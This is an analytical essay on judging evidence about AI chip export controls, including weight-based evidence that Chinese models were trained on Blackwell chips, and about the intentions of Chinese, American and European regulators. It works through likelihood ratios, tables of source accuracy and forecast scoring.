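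Press coverage claimed more than the evidence showed. Tom's Hardware referred to training in its headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, and Owen noticed that TechCrunch had done the same. The confusion partly began with Unemployment Labs, which described the six models as reading "Blackwell-trained" in its first main finding but wrote in its summary that the pattern supports this without proving it.

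### Four claims in one

"DeepSeek used banned chips" can mean that Blackwell chips created the model's starting weights, that they trained the model, that they were in China, or that somebody broke the law. The evidence for these claims gets weaker in roughly that order.

The weight analysis directly supports the claim about the starting weights. It is nearly conclusive for V4-Flash, where the team ruled out AMD and reproduced whole rows on a real chip, and slightly weaker for the others.

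Creating the starting weights takes very little of the time needed to train a large model, so a lab could do it on one machine and train on another. But the training program normally generates the starting weights on the chips it is about to use. The 24 known cases support this, because the chips developers announced, usually the ones they trained on, never conflicted with the starting chips the method detected. This evidence is weaker for a lab that owns several kinds of chip. Reuters reported that Huawei's chips were used for some of V4's training, and the weight analysis can't show how the labs divided the work among their chips.

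If V4-Pro was trained on Blackwell chips, Unemployment Labs estimates that it needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 Hopper chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. The Information's "thousands" of chips is therefore the right order of magnitude. The estimate for V4-Pro is rough, however, with a full range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

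The chips' location is much less certain, because a chip in Malaysia leaves the same pattern as one in Inner Mongolia. The evidence that the chips DeepSeek used were in China is still the testimony of The Information's six sources and one American official. Renting chips abroad is a realistic alternative. Owen cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies rent many of the data centres there.

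The weights do offer one small clue. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips typically go into eight-chip servers, the kind that The Information's sources described, while the GB200 and GB300 usually come in racks of 72. The smuggling story therefore fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro, which would have needed about 30 of these racks. Each rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang once said they were too big to smuggle.

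At least one export-controlled Nvidia rack apparently reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that on 27 November Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack to a data centre in Shanghai. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the lender's filings gave the rack's serial number. A second company had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The site has ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States suspects of smuggling chips.

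Loan filings are good evidence because the people who wrote them weren't trying to influence a debate about export controls. A borrower might exaggerate the collateral, but the lender has a reason to check that it exists, and Nvidia could look up the serial number to see where it sent the rack. Bloomberg's discovery makes it more plausible that Blackwell racks can reach China, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek had any. Nobody has connected this site with DeepSeek, and one rack holds about 3 percent of the chips V4-Pro probably needed.

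*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 65 times the power that DeepSeek's allocation of Huawei chips would need. The estimate comes from the firm's own data, so readers have to take most of it on trust, and it doesn't show which labs got the chips.

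Moonshot's case looks different. Kratsios said the company had used chips in Thailand, and The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A company that could train its models on smuggled chips at home wouldn't expect such a long delay. K3's Blackwell pattern is therefore no reason to think the chips were in China.

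Whether anybody broke the law depends mostly on where the chips were and who owned them. Shipping Blackwells to China without a licence is illegal, so if DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, somebody broke American law, though that might have been a dealer and not DeepSeek. But the rules for renting are different. The fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," and that a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to chips in Malaysia. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, made the same distinction in July between buying Blackwell systems, which was illegal, and renting time on them, which apparently wasn't.

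Kratsios blurred this distinction by presenting both the servers Moonshot acquired and those it used in Thailand as a breach of export rules. If Moonshot only rented the Thai chips, he was probably wrong about that part. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that new American rules will curb Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. But the six models were public before the rules, so the rules aren't evidence that the labs had done anything illegal.

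### How the early sources did

| Source | Claim | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Information's six people, December 2025 | DeepSeek was using thousands of Blackwell chips | Very probably right |
| | Dealers smuggled them in eight-chip servers | Unconfirmed, and a poor fit for V4-Pro |
| Nvidia, December 2025 | Smuggling on this pattern seems far-fetched | Less convincing since Bloomberg found the rack |
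| Unnamed US official, February 2026 | DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell | Very probably right |
| | The chips were likely in Inner Mongolia | Unconfirmed |
| | DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators | Wrong about the most important one |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips | Right |
| | DeepSeek had only old Hoppers | Very probably wrong |
| Kratsios, July 2026 | Moonshot used GB300s | The chip type fits |
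| | Some were in Thailand | Unconfirmed, but plausible |

The anonymous sources were more accurate than Nvidia, which spoke on the record, and more accurate than a careful newsletter working from published documents. But outsiders have confirmed only the type of chip, which doesn't show that the sources were also right about the smuggling route.

Kratsios named the GB300 almost four months before the weight analysis put K3 in the group that includes it. Someone who knew only that Moonshot had Blackwells would have had about an even chance of naming a chip in the right group, so his success is modest evidence that he had real information.

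The official's failed prediction also shows that the American government's access, whatever it was, didn't extend to what DeepSeek would do before publishing. DeepSeek didn't name its chips, but it left the traces of its starting values in the weights, probably because nobody there expected anyone to look.

### What to believe in March 2026

An analyst in March 2026 had The Information's article, the official's statement, Nvidia's reply and DeepSeek's silence. Suppose the analyst had initially put the chance that DeepSeek was training V4 on Blackwell chips at one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, because DeepSeek had always relied on Nvidia and needed better hardware, but Blackwells were hard to get.

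The Information's account was detailed, and the outlet would have risked its reputation if it were false. But the sources might have shared an origin, so a likelihood ratio of 4 for the whole story seems fair. The official may have relied partly on the same people, so a ratio of 2 is enough there. Nvidia's reply and DeepSeek's silence were about equally likely either way, and can be left out:

> 1/2 × 4 × 2 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80 percent

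An analyst who treated the six people as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have multiplied the odds by 729 and become almost certain before the official spoke. An analyst who treated Nvidia's reply as conclusive would have kept the probability at a third or below. The first analyst would have been right about the chips, but just as certain about the smuggling route, which is still unconfirmed.

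The table gives rough estimates for DeepSeek's V4 in March and in December, after the weight analysis and Bloomberg's tracing. Others could reasonably choose somewhat different numbers.

| Claim about V4 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips created the starting weights | 80% | 98% |
| Blackwell chips did much of the training | 80% | 93% |
| At least some of those chips were in China | 65% | 75% |
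| Somebody broke American export law to supply them | 70% | 80% |

The last figure is slightly higher than the one above it because selling Blackwells to a Chinese-owned company abroad is also illegal. Both figures rose mainly because it is now clearer that DeepSeek had Blackwells at all. If the analyst was advising on whether to fund customs inspections or the policing of overseas rentals, the answer depended on where the chips were. The evidence on that was only a little better in December than in March.

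## How can claims about a foreign regulator's intentions be weighed?

Outsiders could test which kind of chip generated the starting values of DeepSeek's V4, because faint traces of those values survive in the published model, but a regulator's intention leaves no such trace. Sometimes there is no settled intention. The officials may not have decided, two agencies may want different things, or a minister may have announced a plan mainly to impress somebody.

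*Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996) explains part of the problem by distinguishing secrets from mysteries. Nye had recently chaired the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments for the American government. A secret is something a spy can steal, such as the size of a warhead on a Soviet missile. A mystery is a question that even the people being spied on can't answer. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later. Yeltsin was, but he couldn't have known that in January 1996.

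Claims about regulators often combine secrets and mysteries. Whether a ministry has drafted a rule is a secret, and one honest official can settle it. Whether the government will adopt the rule may be a mystery, in which case the same official can only offer an opinion. So it helps to ask whether anybody has made the decision yet before asking how good a source is.

Nye thought analyzing mysteries required open sources and several groups of analysts. In his experience, State Department analysts tended to be optimistic and Defense Department analysts pessimistic, with the CIA in between. He attributed this to the people they worked with, since diplomats look for signs of hope and generals need to hear the worst case. Readers can get a similar range of views on AI by following people who hope for an agreement with the other country and people who expect a conflict.

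Another approach is to work out what would follow from each possible decision. Analysts in Beijing can't find out whether Washington will tighten its chip controls if President Trump hasn't made up his mind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates that American computing capacity in 2030 will be three to five times what Chinese firms can use if Trump prefers deals, and five to seventeen times if he enforces the controls strictly. The ranges depend on how many chips China can make, which is also still unknown.

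### Is China's leadership racing to build general AI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It also called for multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top defence priority rating for their supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

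The key findings of USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) support a different claim, that China's leaders were giving priority to AI, investing heavily and developing military uses, with "mixed success", while the United States led in chips, cloud computing and models. None of these findings mentions AGI. Critics pointed out that the term appeared only a handful of times in the report's almost 800 pages, always where the commission recommended that America build it. They also noted that China's 2017 AI plan set targets for the size of an industry, as one would expect from ordinary industrial policy.

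The commission's definition of AGI was also a problem because it combined two very different standards. It covered systems "as good as or better than" humans in every kind of thinking, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A country could be trying to meet the first standard without attempting the second.

The critics' argument has a limit, because a government can keep a race secret. The commission's chapter recalls Project 596, the programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. But the commission said it based the chapter on a public hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research, so it doesn't seem to have been hinting at secret evidence.

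Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave Axios (2025) a different justification. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This might be a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that China was racing, because Kuiken could have said the same if it wasn't. Acting on the assumption could also help make it true, if Beijing responded to an American crash programme with one of its own.

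The best new evidence came in March 2026 with China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. One clause calls for exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, explains that this can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and needn't have the connotations of the English "AGI". It describes "exploring" as a cautious word that implies no deadline. A forum post had a less cautious title, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, although its author noted that the subject got less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

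Most other readers of the plan also emphasised using AI over racing to build the most advanced system. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* found that Beijing was prioritising the spread of practical applications through the economy. But they were all reading the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the leaders want than agreement between separate sources would be.

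By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining wide adoption with the pursuit of AGI, and traces the aim to a phrase about "general artificial intelligence" in the 2017 plan. The paper is right that a country can do both. But the 2017 phrase has the same translation problem, so it can't show that officials were already thinking of a machine that could outperform people at everything.

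A rough calculation shows how little the plan should change anyone's mind. Suppose the plan had a 90 percent chance of mentioning general AI if the leaders had ordered a race, and a 60 percent chance if they hadn't, since ministries like to keep up with fashionable terms. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. Suppose its tone had a 30 percent chance of being subdued if they had ordered a race, and a 60 percent chance if they hadn't, for a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.75, which would lower a 30 percent belief in a race to 24 percent.

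In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that the article didn't call for slowing down and may express only the journal's view. The article also appeared a few days before Xi Jinping met Trump, so foreigners may have been part of the intended audience. Even a sincere warning wouldn't rule out a race, since the heads of several American labs have issued similar warnings while building stronger models.

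Chinese companies are much more open about their aims. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". By December 2026 it was therefore clear that some leading Chinese labs wanted to build AGI and that the government wanted to lead the world in using AI, but there was still no good public evidence that the leadership had ordered a national race to AGI.

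The commission could not learn much more by asking. According to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (Guancha, 2026), Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years in July 2026 and complained that it had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. Guancha, a Shanghai news site openly hostile to the commission, quoted the analyst Denis Simon, who explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. He said that letting technology executives speak frankly to it would be risky for China and bring little benefit.

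### Did Beijing ban Nvidia's chips?

Some reports said Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. An instruction like that is a secret and should be easier to establish than a national ambition, but no agency published such an instruction.

On 31 July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The notice didn't tell anyone to stop buying the chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. In August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. On 17 September the Financial Times reported, also citing unnamed people, that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a different chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

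Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he was disappointed, which suggests he believed the Financial Times report. Two months later the company told investors that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter. It said large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The sales figure is reliable, but the explanation is consistent with either a government order or customers preferring something else. The day before the Financial Times story, Reuters had reported that large Chinese companies had little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, partly because of its price. If so, Beijing gave up very little by telling them not to buy it.

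Reports about the guidance later changed, and the guidance itself may have changed too. After Trump agreed to H200 sales, Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been turning the chip away, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch of imports. The reports could both be accurate, because officials who give instructions by telephone can reverse them without admitting that they ever gave them. That may be why they use the telephone. By October a Chinese university with military ties was naming its H200 supplier on its website, so there can't have been a complete ban that everyone obeyed.

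Anyone who concluded in September 2025 that "China has banned Nvidia" mistook an instruction to certain companies about certain chips for a permanent policy. Beijing's longer-term aim has been steadier, and it can stay the same through many changes in what officials tell companies to buy. In December 2026, Rhodium Group still described that aim as doing without American chips in order to become self-reliant.

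### Europe's pause that wasn't a pause

Europeans can misread their own regulators too. The European Union's AI Act takes effect in stages. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices were due in August 2027.

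| Date | Source | Claim or request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge | Would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if technical standards were late | The standards were late, and the Commission proposed a delay |
| 3 July 2025 | Open letter from the heads of more than 40 companies | Asked for a two-year pause | They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk rules and no pause for general-purpose models |
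| 4 July 2025 | Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier | "There is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause | True of the rules due that August, but not of the high-risk rules |
| 7 November 2025 | Financial Times, from a draft | The Commission was considering delays, including a one-year grace period | Right about the delay, though the details changed |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission's formal proposal | High-risk rules to start by December 2027, or August 2028 for products | Parliament and the member states agreed on those two dates in May 2026 |

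Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, may not have been lying when he denied in July that the rules would be delayed. The Commission may not yet have decided, in which case even its own staff couldn't have known. But he would probably have denied a delay either way, because companies would have stopped preparing for the rules as soon as he admitted that they might be postponed. His denial therefore deserved a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether the high-risk rules would be delayed. A spokesman is more informative when he stops denying something, as Regnier did when the drafts leaked in November and he said that a "reflection" was under way on delaying parts of the Act.

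Virkkunen's remark was the most useful of the early statements because it included a condition that outsiders could check. The European standards bodies had already said that they would miss their deadline. A reader who combined the two statements in June could have expected some delay without relying on leaks. The companies' letter was good evidence of what they wanted, but they had strong reason to ask for more than they expected to get. The letter probably also helped cause the delay, so it is hard to treat as a forecast.

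The leaked draft was the strongest evidence before the announcement, but it described only what the Commission was considering. Parliament and the member states had to agree to any change to the Act, and no Commission official knew in November what they would accept.

### Which records show what a regulator wants

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule | What one agency wants now | Other agencies or companies may get it weakened |
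| Legislative plan | Which laws officials expect to work on | A law can stay on the list for years |
| Model registry | Which products the regulator has allowed, and how fast | Refusals and abandoned applications don't appear |
| Enforcement decision | What the regulator is prepared to punish | It comes late, and officials may pick a case for publicity |
| Budget | What a government will pay for | Local spending and secret programmes may be missing |

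Comparing a draft rule with the final version often reveals more about a regulator's intentions than reading either alone. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules requiring everything a generative AI service produced to be true and accurate. The final version in July, which six other agencies also signed, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that companies didn't offer to the public. The CAC may have changed its mind, but it is at least as likely that the economic ministries among the signatories wanted looser rules.

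Alex Colville wrote in Lingua Sinica that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces the party's control over information, while the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, want the AI sector to grow. The labs side with the ministry and the commission but need the CAC's permission to offer their models in China. A source who says that "Beijing" wants looser rules may be describing only one of these agencies.

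A law listed in a legislative plan may still be a long way off. China's cabinet included an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee again promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that the wording was the same as the previous year's, except that AI now had its own sentence, and concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent. Victor argues that official media are useful because they closely follow the party's preferences, so changes in wording can signal changes in policy. But anyone who compares enough documents will find some difference, and giving AI its own sentence is a very small one. Before a document appears, it helps to write down which changes would matter.

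A private remark is most useful when it predicts something that will later appear in the records. Colville's late-night contact, for example, described the CAC as hands-off. If that was true, the CAC should have gone on approving models quickly, punished few companies and preferred guidance to binding rules. After Colville's trip, the CAC published opinions on using AI agents safely, so it hadn't been ignoring the industry. But opinions are milder than rules, so the contact may still have been right. A series of fines in 2027 wouldn't prove the contact wrong about 2026 either, because Colville's industry sources expected the CAC to become stricter eventually.

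### What unofficial dialogues can reveal

People who attend unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western experts often return with views on what Chinese officials think about AI safety. They usually heard those views from scientists and think-tank researchers, some of whom advise the government but may not know what ministers have decided.

The Chinese participants also need permission. Since 2016, according to Victor, China's education ministry has required academics to get their university's approval for foreign trips and collaborations, and in 2020 universities began applying the rule to online events. A professor's presence at a dialogue therefore shows that an institution considered the meeting acceptable, but officials may not share the professor's opinions, and colleagues with less convenient opinions may not have got permission. Western participants have more freedom, but those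 who work for AI labs also need their employer's consent and seldom speak against the lab.

These participants can report well how influential experts argue, which proposals they refuse to discuss and which words they think officials would accept. They are much weaker sources on what officials will do. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. The scientists were probably sincere, but they didn't run the AI companies. Two years later, Zhipu and American labs were openly hoping for models that train themselves.

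Even contacts close to the regulators can miss a change. After the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in Asia Society's collection that such contacts understood "safety" mainly as control of information. He expected proposals about losing control of AI to make little headway with the authorities. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they called "super intelligence". *Qiushi* published its warning in November. Graylin's contacts may have described the regulators correctly while the party's leaders were moving in another direction. If a small circle makes the decisions, people one level below may not learn of them until late.

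Participants in official talks speak for their governments, but they are more likely to read from a script. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's published record of the meeting was short and added little detail, according to jacquesthibs. When two governments describe the same conversation, the claims that appear in both accounts are the safest to rely on.

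### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Almost nothing that happens could disprove claims like "China takes AI safety seriously" or "Brussels is backing away from regulation." A claim about intentions becomes testable when its author says who will do what by what date, which record will show it, and how probable it is.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicted in October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. This is already better than most such claims, because anyone can see whether a model is available. But it has no date, and labs might close their models for commercial reasons without any pressure from the government. Splitting it in two would solve both problems:

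There is a 60 percent chance that, by 31 December 2027, at least two of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu will have kept the weights of their strongest model private for six months after releasing it. The evidence will be the companies' own pages and Hugging Face. There is a 30 percent chance that, by the same date, a Chinese government body will have published a rule that restricts the release of model weights. The evidence will be the Chinese text of the rule, and anonymous reports of private instructions will not count.

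The probabilities are only illustrations. If the first event happens and the second doesn't, the forecaster was right about the models but has no proof that Beijing was responsible. Because the second claim excludes private instructions, it could be judged false even if officials had phoned every lab. But including them would let the forecaster claim success based on a rumour.

Readers can treat the claim about a race to AGI the same way. Someone who holds this view could predict that by the end of 2027 a central government document will give a named programme a budget and a deadline for building general AI. If they object that the programme would be secret, they should say what else would reveal it, such as a state-run computing cluster far larger than any company's. If they can't name anything, no evidence could change their mind, and readers should give the claim little weight.

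A simple way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

> score = (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

Suppose two people in July 2025 estimated the chance that the European Commission would propose no delay to the AI Act that year. One believed the spokesman and said 95 percent, which scores 0.90. The other had noticed that the standards were late and said 40 percent, which scores 0.16. A single result could be luck, but after twenty or thirty forecasts an editor would have a fair idea of whose judgment about the Commission to trust.

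A forecaster can allow for changes of plan by recording what a source said the plan was on a particular day separately from the probability that the plan would last. If the Commission's files for July 2025 ever become public, they may show that Regnier described its position correctly. But companies deciding whether to keep preparing for August 2026 needed an estimate of how likely that position was to last.
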